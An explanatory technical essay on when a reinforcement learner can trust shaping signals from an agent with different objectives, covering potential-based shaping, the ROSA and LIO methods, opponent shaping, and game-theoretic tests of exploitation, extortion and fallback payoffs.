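# Trusting shaping signals from an agent with different objectives

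## Shapers, learners and what trust means

In reinforcement learning, shaping means adding something to an agent's experience to change what it learns. The agent that adds it is the shaper, and the agent whose behaviour changes is the learner. A shaping signal is anything the shaper sends or does for this purpose, such as a reward, a payment, a message or a pattern of play. Unlike a programmer who shapes the rewards of her own system, a shaper with its own objective may have reason to mislead the learner. The learner, or whoever built it, then needs grounds for deciding which signals to follow.

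*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a small game that illustrates the problem. Agent A1 earns 10 points for leaving a room by a door. The door opens only if agent A2 pulls a lever, and A1 loses points at every step until then. A2 loses 1 point whenever it moves and cannot earn a positive reward from the game, so left alone it does best by staying where it is. But A1 can send A2 rewards. If A1 sends 2 points for each pull of the lever, pulling earns A2 a net 1 point while staying earns 0, so A2 learns to pull.

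A2 can see where both agents stand, but it learns from a single reward total, which doesn't include A1's 10 points. If the lever also opened a door for A2, worth 10 points to A2, a well-meaning tutor might send the same 2 points to carry A2 past the first penalty. Until A2 came across its own door, it couldn't tell the tutor from A1 by its rewards.

### Reward, policy and update

At each step, a reinforcement learner observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. It picks actions according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each action in every state. Its own reward is the part of the reward that comes from its task or from its principal (the person or organisation it works for), excluding anything a shaper adds.

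The learner tries to maximise its return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Yang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so a point a hundred steps away is worth about 0.37 now. One can read $\gamma$ as an interest rate or as the chance that the interaction continues for another step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) credits the mathematician John Nash with pointing out, in the early 1950s, that the two readings are equivalent.

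In the set-up of Yang and colleagues, learner $j$ receives at each step

$$r^j = r^{j,\text{env}} + \sum_{i \neq j} r^j_{\eta^i},$$

its own reward plus whatever the other agents send it. After an episode it makes a policy update, a small change to the parameters of its policy that raises the probability of actions which a high return followed. The update works from the summed reward. A point from A1 therefore moves the policy exactly as far as a point from the task.

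A naive learner makes such updates while treating the other agent as a fixed part of the environment. Opponent shaping, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead assumes that the other players are also learning and that an agent can try to influence how they learn, as *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) summarises it.

Much of the shaper's advantage comes from its longer timescale. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained small language models to play repeated games against each other. The learner revised its policy after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper revised its policy only after five episodes, based on the total it had earned across all of them. A move that lost the shaper points in the first episode could still increase its total if it changed what the learner did in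 the fifth. The learner's training took no account of points earned after the current episode.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and commitment

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can do better by changing its own choice alone. It need not be a good outcome for anybody, and the standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Each player's payoff depends on both choices:

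| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $R$ (mutual cooperation) | $S$ (sucker's payoff) |
| Defect | $T$ (temptation) | $P$ (mutual defection) |

The payoffs satisfy $T > R > P > S$. Defecting earns a player $T$ instead of $R$ if the other cooperates, and $P$ instead of $S$ if the other defects. Since defecting is always better, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players prefer $R$ to $P$. Theorists often add the condition that $R$ is at least the average of $T$ and $S$. Without it, two players could do better by taking turns defecting than by always cooperating.

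Experimenters use different payoffs. The most common, according to *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, are $T=5$, $R=3$, $P=1$ and $S=0$, while Yang and colleagues use 0, −1, −2 and −3. A score of 0 is the worst possible result with the first set and the best with the second, so readers need to know the four payoffs to interpret a score.

Players can sometimes escape a bad equilibrium by commitment, which means removing one of their own later options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry describes a landowner who threatens to build a sewage plant beside a neighbour's land unless the neighbour sells at a lower price. Building the plant would hurt both of them, so the neighbour can ignore the threat. The threat becomes credible if the landowner first signs a contract, cancellable only if the neighbour sells, to supply farmers with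 treated sewage.

A promise to pay has the same weakness as a threat. Once A2 has pulled the lever and the door is open, A1 gains nothing in that episode by paying. A1 still has a reason to pay because A2 is still learning and would gradually go back to staying put without the payment, so A2's continued learning partly substitutes for a contract.

### Channels of shaping

A shaper can influence a learner's updates most directly by writing an added reward into the learner's reward channel. This reward is a number that has no value outside training. Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues (2023) built such a shaper in *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners*. In each state, it decides whether to add a bonus to the reward of a second agent, the Controller, which is learning the task.

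A payment also arrives as reward, but the payer normally gives something up to make it. In the general method of Yang and colleagues, for example, the objective that trains an agent how to give rewards includes a cost for the rewards it gives. A message changes no payoff and works only by changing what the learner expects to happen. A shaper can also send nothing and just play, so that only its moves affect which actions the learner finds rewarding. The language models that Garcia Segura and colleagues studied could shape others only in this last way.

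The natural way to judge any signal is against the fallback payoff, which is what the learner would earn, in its own reward, by ignoring the signal. Some channels are easier to ignore than others. A learner can discard a message, leave a bonus out of its updates, or choose as if a payment were absent. (Yang and colleagues assumed that their learners could not reject an incentive, but suggested that a more intelligent agent might accept some and refuse others.) Play is harder to ignore, because the other player's moves affect the learner's payoff whether or not the learner takes them into account. For shaping through play, the sensible fallback is the payoff that the learner can guarantee by its own choice whatever the shaper does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that payoff is $P$, because a player who always defects never gets less.

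### How objectives differ

In a zero-sum game, the players' objectives are fully opposed because every gain to one is an equal loss to the other. In Matching Pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. In experiments by Garcia Segura and colleagues, two naive learners each averaged close to 0. When a shaper replaced one of them, the shaper averaged 0.99 a round and the learner −0.99. In such a game, no signal that benefits the shaper can be worth following, and the learner can protect itself only by playing unpredictably.

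In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the room with the lever, the agents' objectives are partly opposed. Both agents can do better than they would without any influence, but they disagree about who should make the sacrifice. Most of the difficult cases are like this, because a learner that refuses all influence gives up those gains.

A shaper and a learner can also have different objectives when they share a goal but face different penalties. The shaper that Mguni and colleagues designed receives the Controller's reward as part of its own, so it benefits when the Controller does well. But it also incurs a fixed penalty each time it switches its bonuses on, and it receives a separate bonus when the Controller reaches rarely visited states. The penalty is meant to make the shaper selective about where it helps. This shaper has no incentive to sabotage the task, but it may withhold guidance that would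 help the Controller when the benefit to the shaper doesn't outweigh the penalty.

### Three tests of trust

To say that a learner can trust a shaping signal might mean any of three things, and each gives a separate test.

The policy test: does following the signal leave the learner's best policy unchanged? Mguni and colleagues write the condition as

$$\arg\max_{\pi} \tilde v^{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} v^{\pi},$$

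where $v^\pi$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the learner's own reward and $\tilde v^\pi$ is its expected return with the shaper's additions. A learner that trains all the way to the best policy then ends up doing what it would have done anyway, whoever sent the signal and for whatever reason. Potential-based shaping, which constructs the added rewards so that they cancel over a trajectory, passes this test by design.

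A learner passes the fallback test if it ends no worse off than its fallback payoff. Mguni and colleagues also have a closely related condition. After some finite number of learning steps, the policy learned with shaping must earn at least as much as the policy learned without it, counting only the environment's reward. That restriction is essential because, if the shaper's bonus points counted, a learner could pass the test merely by obeying. A payment from the shaper should count only if the principal can keep or use it.

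A shaper passes the manipulation test if it gains nothing by exploiting the way the learner learns. The test compares the highest payoff the shaper can get from a fixed strategy with the highest it can get by changing strategy as the learner adapts. If changing strategy yields more, the shaper is benefiting from the learner's update rule and not just from its position in the game. Theorists make the comparison exact with measures of regret, which is how much more the learner would have gained by acting differently.

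In the room with the lever, the same offer can fail one test and pass another. Suppose the 2 points are money, A2's principal keeps them, and A1 pays for every pull as long as the game goes on. The offer then fails the policy test, because it changes A2's best policy from staying to pulling, but it passes the fallback test, because A2 nets +1 per episode instead of 0.

Suppose that A2's developers stop its training once it pulls reliably, then deploy the frozen policy. A1 can now stop paying. A2 will keep pulling at a loss of 1 point an episode, and A1 will keep all 10 of its points instead of 8. The arrangement fails the manipulation test. In time it also fails the fallback test, because a thousand unpaid episodes wipe out what A2 earned in a thousand paid ones. If the 2 points were only numbers in A2's reward channel, and not money, its principal was losing a point an episode from the start.

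A signal can also pass the policy test and fail the fallback test. An added reward may leave the best policy unchanged but still lead the learner to spend a long time on unhelpful behaviour. A learner with a limited training budget will then perform worse than it would have unaided. Mguni and colleagues state their two conditions separately and note that poorly chosen shaping rewards can worsen an agent's performance.

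### Influence, extortion and exploitation

Influence is a neutral term for any change in the learner's policy that the shaper's signal causes. It can leave both sides better off even when the shaper pursues only its own reward. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if both hunt stag, but hunting stag fails without a partner, and hunting hare brings a smaller but certain reward. In experiments by Garcia Segura and colleagues, pairs of naive learners settled on hare in 90% of runs, with an average reward of 1.30 each. With a shaper in the pair, both players averaged about 3.96.

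Extortion is a demand for a larger share. William Press and Freeman Dyson found in 2012 that a player in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can, by its own strategy alone, enforce a linear relation between the two players' payoffs. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* starts from this result. An extortioner might take three points above $P$ for every point above $P$ that the learner gets. Cooperating is the learner's best reply, because its score rises with the extortioner's. The learner gets a poor share but ends above $P$, so extortion passes the fallback test. *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* notes that if the ratio is one to one, the strategy is tit-for-tat, which repeats the other player's last move and claims no extra share.

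Exploitation benefits the shaper and leaves the learner below its fallback payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of Garcia Segura and colleagues, where mutual defection gave each player 1 a round, the shaper averaged 3.96 and the learner 0.10. An extortioner could not have done this, because the relation it enforces would put its own payoff below the mutual-defection payoff $P$ whenever the learner's was below $P$.

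Payments can have the same effect. When Yang and colleagues paired an agent that could pay with an ordinary learner, the payer defected and the learner cooperated. The two agents' own rewards summed to about −3, which in this version of the game means about −3 for the learner, compared with −2 if both had defected. The experiment did not deduct the payments from the payer's reward. The researchers leave open how to prevent an agent from misusing its power to reward others.

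The game of Chicken is harder to classify. Two drivers head towards each other, and each prefers to go straight while the other swerves, but if neither swerves, they crash. The shaper that Garcia Segura and colleagues trained almost entirely stopped swerving early on, as if it had committed to going straight, and the learner gave way. The shaper averaged 2.98 and the learner 1.01. Swerving secures about 1 against any opponent, so the learner did not fall below its fallback payoff, and the shaper's influence was hard bargaining rather than exploitation. But the learner earned only about half of the 2.00 that naive learners averaged against each other, so a learner can pass the fallback test and still do poorly.

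## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A learner that cannot tell a tutor from a manipulator could still follow added rewards if their form made the sender's motives irrelevant. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described a form that comes close, called potential-based shaping. They gave every state a number and, for each move, added the new state's number minus the old state's number to the reward. They proved that these additions leave the best policy unchanged, whatever the numbers are.

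### Why the added rewards cancel

A potential, $\Phi$, is a function that assigns a number to every state. When the learner moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives an added reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the learner's own discount factor. The learner gets credit for the state it enters and gives back the credit for the state it leaves.

To prove the theorem, take any path $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ and add up the discounted additions along it:

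$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The learner gains $\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$ on entering each intermediate state $s_t$ and loses the same amount on leaving it, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. If the potential is bounded and the path never ends, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero and the total shaping reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The learner's policy doesn't affect where it starts, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

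The guarantee also covers nearly best policies, as *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes. A policy within 1 point of the best shaped return is also within 1 point of the best return in the learner's own reward. So a learner that trains long enough in a fixed environment passes the fallback test as well as the policy test.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) gives the same result in terms of action values. An action's value is the return the learner expects if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, so the best action stays the best. But if the potential depends on both the state and the action, the values fall by different amounts, and the learner must add the potentials back before it compares actions.

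Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other kind of added reward for moving between states can make a worse policy look best in some environment. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, states the qualifications: a designer can still multiply all rewards by a positive number or add a constant, and knowledge of the particular environment may make other forms safe. A learner without that knowledge has no other form to rely on. (A payment meant to change the best policy obviously can't take this form.)

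Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, show what goes wrong when a shaping reward is not based on a potential. They trained agents to cross a small grid and gave some of them a bonus for every step towards the goal, with no penalty for stepping away. An agent could then step back and forth between two squares and collect the bonus on every forward step. They calculated that the discounted gain from doing this forever was about 2.0, of the same order as the reward for reaching the goal. In 20 runs with this bonus, no agent learned the task. A potential based on the same distance would have cancelled nearly all the gain, because the agent would have lost each bonus on stepping back.

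### ROSA, a shaper that learns

In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) pointed out that earlier proofs assumed a potential that stays fixed during learning. A shaper that adapts to the learner will break that assumption. They extended the guarantee to potentials that vary with time, according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025). For the guarantee to hold, the shaper must subtract the same potential when the learner leaves a state that it used when the learner entered. If the potential was 5 on entry and the shaper later revises it to 8, it must still subtract 5 for that visit.

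The shaper that Mguni and colleagues built follows the same idea. They call the whole system ROSA, for Reinforcement Learning Optimising Shaping Algorithm. When the shaper decides to switch its shaping on, it picks a number $a_t$ from a menu of whole numbers, and the Controller's reward grows by

$$a_t - \frac{a_{t-1}}{\gamma}.$$

The shaper's numbers serve as the potential. Dividing the previous number by $\gamma$ offsets the extra discounting that comes from deducting it one step later.

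Once the shaping is on, it continues until an outside random rule stops it. The shaper receives a fixed penalty, the switching cost, once per spell of shaping. It also receives a bonus for unfamiliar states, which the Controller never receives. This bonus came in two versions. One used the error of a neural network trained to predict the output of a second, fixed network. This error falls as states become familiar. The other was $1/(n+1)$ for a state that the Controller had visited $n$ times.

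Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the shaper picks 2, then 5, then 0:

| Step | Shaper's number | Added reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 − 2/0.9 ≈ 2.78 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 − 5/0.9 ≈ −5.56 | −4.5 |

The discounted additions total zero. They would still total zero if the shaper had picked 500 instead of 5, because the deduction would have grown with the credit.

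### Balances that stay unpaid

If the episode in the example ends after step 1, the Controller avoids the final deduction and keeps 4.5. If the Controller can end the episode itself, it has a reason to do so, and its best policy may change. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) explains that ordinary potentials have the same problem. The leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ depends on the final state, which the agent can influence. The usual remedy is to set the last potential to zero. In the example, the shaper's number at step 1 would be 0 instead of 5, the added reward would be −2/0.9, and the total would again be zero.

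ROSA needs this remedy more than once an episode. The proof in Mguni and colleagues' appendix adds up the rewards over each spell of shaping, and they cancel only if the shaper's number is zero whenever shaping switches on or off. The researchers impose this condition and say it is easy to ensure. It may be easy when one team programs both agents, but a shaper with different objectives would benefit from breaking the condition. It could raise its number to 5 in a state where it wanted the Controller to go, stop shaping without taking the added reward back, and repeat this on every visit. The Controller would then earn extra reward overall for going there. The learner's side therefore has to calculate the added rewards itself and enforce the zeros, leaving the shaper to choose only the numbers in between.

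The published version of ROSA does not meet the conditions exactly. In its pseudocode, the last step of a spell credits the Controller with a new number that no later step deducts. The added reward also uses a discount factor of 0.95, while the Controller learns with 0.99. This kind of mismatch matters because the deductions no longer match the credits. If the shaper in the table calculates with 0.9 but the learner discounts at 0.99, the three additions total about −0.70 instead of zero. With ordinary potentials, the formula for a mismatch between 0.95 and 0.99 is

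$$-\Phi(s_0) - 0.04\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.99^t\,\Phi(s_{t+1}).$$

The second term reduces the learner's reward for as long as it stays in a state with a positive potential. A learner that stays forever in a state with potential 1 loses 4 points, so a hostile shaper could drive it away from a good state by giving that state a high potential.

Mguni and colleagues also standardised rewards and then clipped them to between −1 and 1. Clipping alone would turn the additions in the table into 1, 1 and −1, for a discounted total of 1.09. Bahrpeyma finds more generally that shaping theory and practice often diverge in modern systems, which rescale rewards and reuse old experience.

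Time limits also leave a balance, because an agent that runs out of time isn't in a final state with potential zero. In the experiments of Khabibullaev and Dandekar, episodes lasted at most 324 steps and $\gamma$ was 0.99, so the balance at the time limit was about 4% of the last potential. This was negligible because their potentials were around 1 in size. A hostile shaper could choose a potential of 1,000 and leave a balance of about 39, when the reward for reaching the goal is at most 1. To rely on the guarantee at a time limit, a learner has to limit the size of the potentials or deduct the final balance.

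### What holds against a hostile shaper

Mguni and colleagues' first result, Proposition 1(i), states that the Controller's best policy in the shaped task is also its best policy in the original one, whatever policy the shaper follows. The proof uses only the cancellation, not the shaper's objective, so the result also holds for a shaper that wants the Controller to fail, as long as the conditions on zeros and discounting are met.

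Proposition 1(ii), by contrast, depends on the shaper's objective containing the Controller's reward. It states that the shaper's best policy maximises the Controller's return, measured in the Controller's own reward. The added rewards cancel, the bonuses for unfamiliar states run out, and the researchers treat the switching costs as a constant, so only the Controller's own return remains in the shaper's objective. If the shaper instead received the negative of that return, it would gain most from the worst policy the Controller could learn.

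Under Proposition 2, ROSA also meets the researchers' condition on performance, so the Controller eventually does at least as well with the shaper as without it. This result assumes that the two agents' learning converges, and the convergence proof treats them as a team that maximises one shared function. A hostile shaper and its target share no such function, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

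This support is weaker than it looks, even for a friendly shaper. The number of learning steps required is finite but could exceed any realistic training budget. The proof also assumes that one number of steps is enough for every margin of error, but convergence guarantees only that each margin has its own number. Once the Controller has finished learning, the shaper does best by staying off, because the additions cancel and each switch carries a penalty. Any benefit must therefore come while the Controller is still learning, which is also when a hostile shaper can do harm. So whether ROSA speeds up learning must be tested mainly by experiment.

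### What the ROSA experiments tested

Mguni and colleagues compared ROSA with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with several methods that add rewards for curiosity or learn shaping rewards in other ways. They began with three mazes:

- One maze had a goal worth 0.5 that was easy to reach and a goal worth 1 that was harder. The shaper learned to put bonuses on the path to the better goal, and the Controller's visits to the worse one declined.
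- Another had two rooms joined by a gateway, with a small penalty at every step and a reward of 1 at the goal. ROSA solved it, and the other methods failed.
- A third had a large region with nothing in it. A curiosity method kept rewarding the agent for exploring the region, while ROSA's shaper learned to ignore it.

The researchers then tested ROSA on four harder tasks with rare rewards. ROSA clearly beat the best alternative at balancing a pole and at the Atari game Gravitar, and roughly matched it at Solaris and Super Mario.

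Without switching decisions, ROSA's shaper had to add rewards in every state, and the Controller in one maze took almost 50,000 more steps to reach an average return of 0.5. ROSA still beat plain PPO without the shaper's bonus for unfamiliar states. But it worked well only when the switching cost was between about 0.01 and 0.1, and the cost needed tuning for each task.

In another test, more relevant to trust, the researchers made a Controller act more randomly, so that it was likely to drift towards the worse of two goals. The shaper counteracted the drift by giving stronger bonuses near the start. A shaper that can adjust its signals to a learner's weakness could also make that weakness worse if it had the opposite objective. The experiments show how much a friendly shaper can help, but they don't measure the possible damage because none of them gave the shaper an opposed objective.

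### Slow and misdirected learning

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) concerns learners that keep a table of estimated action values and update it after each step. It proves that, given the same experiences, a learner with potential-based shaping makes exactly the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial estimates include the potential. For most common ways of choosing actions, the two also behave identically. A misleading potential therefore does the same damage as misleading initial estimates, which the learner can correct only if it has the relevant experience.

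Suppose a learner must choose between two doors, one leading to a room worth 1 point and the other to a room worth 0. A hostile shaper gives the better room a potential of −1,000. The learner then behaves as if it had initially estimated the room's value at −1,000. With a learning rate of 0.1, each visit removes a tenth of the error, so it takes 66 visits before the estimate rises above 0. A learner that usually takes the action it thinks best will enter the room only when it experiments. If it tries the better door once in every hundred attempts, the 66 visits take about 6,600 attempts. The best policy is unchanged, but a learner limited to 5,000 attempts would probably not find it.

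Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured unintended harm of this kind. Their agents had to cross a nine-by-nine grid through the only opening in a line of lava, and stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. The agents could see only part of the grid. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another the length of the shortest safe path. Both followed the exact formula, with a potential of zero at every final state.

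In the first 500,000 training steps with the wider of two fields of view, agents died in the lava in 22.5% of episodes without shaping, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. Shaping increased deaths because every final state must have a potential of 0 to keep the best policy unchanged. The potentials rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and lava also had a potential of 0 because it ends the episode. Halfway along, an agent with the straight-line potential got about 0.5 at once for stepping into the lava and at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. The shaping rewards added up to the same total over the whole episode either way, so dying was never the best policy, but an agent that had only begun to learn could not yet take this into account.

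Shaping also delayed learning in some cases. When a wall replaced the lava and the agents had a narrower view, the straight-line potential lowered their average success during training by 12 percentage points. Three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned that task, while all ten unshaped runs did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested one explanation for the failures and found that it could not fully explain them, but did not determine the cause.

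The evidence comes from only two small tasks with ten runs per condition, and the comparison of deaths was exploratory. The shortest-path potential also raised average success on the lava task, by 27 percentage points with the wider view and 35 with the narrower. But a well-meaning designer might suggest the straight-line distance, and a shaper that searched for the most harmful potential could presumably do more harm. A learner can reduce the risk by fading out the shaping rewards during training, as one algorithm in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* does.

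### Choosing which equilibrium the players reach

So far the environment has been fixed, but when several agents learn together, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping still leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged, however many of the agents receive shaping rewards. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, shaping changes a learner's return only by the starting potential, so its best responses stay the same.

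But most games have more than one equilibrium, and the one that naive learners reach depends on what they happen to try early on, which shaping changes. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with two agents in a short game. The first agent chooses between a safe option, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. After the risky choice, each agent picks one of two actions without consulting the other. They get 10 if the actions match and −10 if they differ. Choosing the safe option is an equilibrium, and so is matching on either action.

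The researchers ran each version of the game 100 times, with 100,000 episodes per run. Without shaping, the agents reached the best outcome 72% of the time. With a potential that favoured matching, they reached it every time. With a potential that favoured a mismatch, they never reached it and instead settled on the safe outcome, worth 9. They did so after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 for unshaped agents, so fast learning is not evidence that a shaping signal is helpful.

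Mismatching is not an equilibrium, so the agents didn't settle on it even though the harmful potential was highest in the mismatch state. They did settle on it when Devlin and Kudenko instead gave plain bonuses of 5, 10 and 30 for entering the states on the way to a mismatch. The agents lost 1 point per episode under potential-based shaping and 20 under the plain bonuses. Once learning has settled, a shaper restricted to potentials can lower the agents' reward by at most the gap between the best and worst equilibria of the original game.

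That gap was small here, but it is larger in the Chicken game that Garcia Segura and colleagues used. Either driver may be the one who swerves, so there are two such equilibria. In each, the driver who swerves gets about 1 a round and the other gets about 3. Suppose the drivers play repeatedly and the shaper wants the learner to be the one who swerves. The shaper assigns a potential of 10 to the state that follows a round in which only the learner swerved, and 0 to every other state.

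With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the learner gets an extra 9 the first time this happens. In every later round that ends the same way, it gets 9 for entering the state and loses 10 for leaving it, a net loss of 1. These losses, discounted, add up to 9, so the potential gives the learner nothing in the long run. But the learner receives the 9 first, and if that leads it to swerve more often in the early rounds, the other driver, who is also learning, finds that going straight earns more reward. From then on, swerving is the learner's best reply under its own reward, and it would remain so if the shaping stopped. The learner ends up with about 1 per round instead of the 3 it would have received in the other equilibrium.

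## Rewards that one learner pays another

Potential-based shaping cannot change a learner's best policy, so it doesn't help an agent that needs the learner to act against the learner's own reward. A2 will keep pulling the lever only if pulling becomes its best policy, so A1 has to give A2 extra reward for pulling it. Yang and colleagues built an agent called LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others) that learns how much reward to give other agents and for which actions.

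### How LIO learns what to pay

If A1 has an extra action, "send 2 points", ordinary reinforcement learning tends not to teach it when to use that action. Reinforcement learning credits an action only with what follows in the same episode. A2 changes its behaviour after many updates, usually several episodes later, so any benefit to A1 may never be credited to sending the points.

An LIO agent chooses its moves with a policy and rewards other agents with a separate incentive function. This function is a neural network that takes in what the agent observes and what the others have just done, and outputs a reward for each of them. The rewards can't be negative, and the researchers capped them at 3 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in their other games.

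Training repeats a cycle. The agents play an episode and pay each other. Each recipient $j$ then updates its policy parameters $\theta^j$ to increase its return, with the payments counted in its reward $r^j$ as before:

$$\max_{\theta^j}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r^j_t\Big].$$

The agents play another episode with their updated policies, $\hat\pi$. Only now does each giver $i$ adjust the parameters $\eta^i$ of its incentive function, to increase its own reward in the new episode minus a cost for what it paid in the old one:

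$$\max_{\eta^i}\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \hat r^{\,i,\text{env}}_t\Big] \;-\; \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t\,\lVert r_{\eta^i,t}\rVert_1 .$$

The last sum is the discounted total of the payments, and $\alpha$ sets how much they count against the giver. The payments don't appear in the giver's return, $J^i$, which is the expectation in this formula. They affect it only by changing what the recipients do, so the giver finds the direction of improvement with the chain rule:

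$$\nabla_{\eta^i} J^i = \sum_{j\neq i} \big(\nabla_{\eta^i}\hat\theta^j\big)^{T}\, \nabla_{\hat\theta^j} J^i .$$

The term in brackets measures how much recipient $j$'s policy changes when the giver changes the reward it gives $j$. The giver multiplies this by how much the policy change affects the giver's own return. To compute this, the giver needs to know or estimate the recipient's policy, observations and rewards, and to know that the recipient learns by reinforcement.

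The Prisoner's Dilemma gives a simple case. In Yang and colleagues' version, $T$ is 0, $R$ is −1, $P$ is −2 and $S$ is −3. Let $\theta$ be the learner's probability of cooperating, and let $\eta_C$ and $\eta_D$ be what the giver pays it for cooperating and for defecting. In the simplest version of the game, where the players remember nothing between rounds, one update changes $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = k\,(\eta_C - \eta_D - 1),$$

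where $k$ is the learning rate divided by $1-\gamma$. Cooperating costs the learner 1 point whatever the giver does, so the learner shifts towards cooperation once the difference in pay exceeds 1. The giver, for its part, gains 2 points a round when the learner cooperates, again whatever its own move. Every update of the incentive function therefore raises $\eta_C$ and lowers $\eta_D$. If both players are LIO agents, each eventually pays the other enough, and Yang and colleagues prove on this basis that they reach mutual cooperation.

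The proof leaves out the cost of paying. The researchers found that this cost drove payments to zero early in training, before either agent could learn what the payments did. The formula for $\Delta\theta$ suggests why. With their learning rate of 0.001 and $\gamma$ of 0.99, $k$ is 0.1, so an extra point of pay for cooperation earns the giver about 0.2 points a round after one update, but costs 0.5 a round if the learner cooperates half the time. The shift in the learner's policy would last beyond the next episode, but LIO counts only the effect of one update. The researchers therefore set the cost weight $\alpha$ to 0.0001 in one game and to 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so payments there cost the giver nothing.

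### What groups of LIO agents achieved

In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, two LIO agents came close to mutual cooperation, with a joint reward near −2. This matched one version of LOLA, a method in which an agent shapes another only through its actions in the game.

The Escape Room game is a symmetric form of the room with the lever. Any agent can leave by the door for 10 points, but only if enough of the others pull the lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1 point. The best possible total is 9 with two agents and one needed at the lever, and 8 with three agents and two needed. Groups of LIO agents came close to both totals. Ordinary learners either stayed put or rushed to the door, and their total was negative. Ordinary learners with a "give reward" action sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs. A version of LIO that had to estimate the other agents'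 policies from their behaviour also solved both games, but more slowly.

The rules did not determine which agents would go to the lever. By the end of training, the agents that pulled it received rewards from other agents for pulling and almost none for their other actions, while the agent that left by the door received almost no rewards from other agents.

Cleanup is a harder game, in which two agents see the map as an image. They earn 1 point for each apple they collect, but apples stop growing if waste builds up in a river, and an agent must leave the apples to clear it. On both a small and a larger map, one LIO agent learned to specialise in cleaning, while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected nearly as many apples as a centrally trained pair rewarded for the joint total. Agents without LIO also learned to clean, but then competed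 for apples.

The agent giving rewards sometimes rewarded the wrong behavior. The researchers tested its incentive function on a scripted agent that fired the cleaning beam and missed. Up to about 35,000 episodes into training, the function gave far larger rewards for successful cleaning than for misses, but after 40,000 it also rewarded misses. The agent's real partner had probably stopped missing by then, so there were no recent examples of failure to learn from.

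These totals don't show how the agents divided the reward. An agent that spends all its time cleaning the river gets almost no reward of its own, so its principal benefits only if the rewards other agents give it are worth something outside training.

### Payment as income and payment as training signal

The difference matters most when only one side can pay. In the lopsided Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, with its joint reward near −3, the payer was an LIO agent that defected while an ordinary learner cooperated. The payment had to exceed the 1 point that cooperating costs. Suppose the LIO agent pays 1.2:

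| | Payer | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect, no payment | −2 | −2 |
| Payer defects, learner cooperates, payment is income | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| Payer defects, learner cooperates, payment is only a training signal | 0 | −3 |
| Both cooperate, no net payment | −1 | −1 |

These figures are calculated from the payoffs; Yang and colleagues do not report them. If the payment is money that leaves the payer's account and reaches the learner's principal, both sides do better than under mutual defection, as they would with any payment between 1 and 2 points, and the learner passes the fallback test. If the payment exists only in the learner's reward channel, the learner ends 1 point below its fallback payoff and the payer gains 2, which is exploitation.

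In the experiment, the payments were only training signals. At the cap of 3 points, the learner's training total would be 0, equal to the best payoff in the game, even though its own reward was the worst. Anyone monitoring only the training total would have thought the learner was doing very well.

*Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) models rewards between players of the Prisoner's Dilemma. It treats the giver's cost and the recipient's gain as independent, so rewards add to total welfare only if the gain exceeds the cost. An LIO recipient counts every point of reward in full, but a more cautious learner could count a reward only at the value its principal can collect. It would then cooperate for 1.2 in money but not for 1.2 points that are worthless to its principal.

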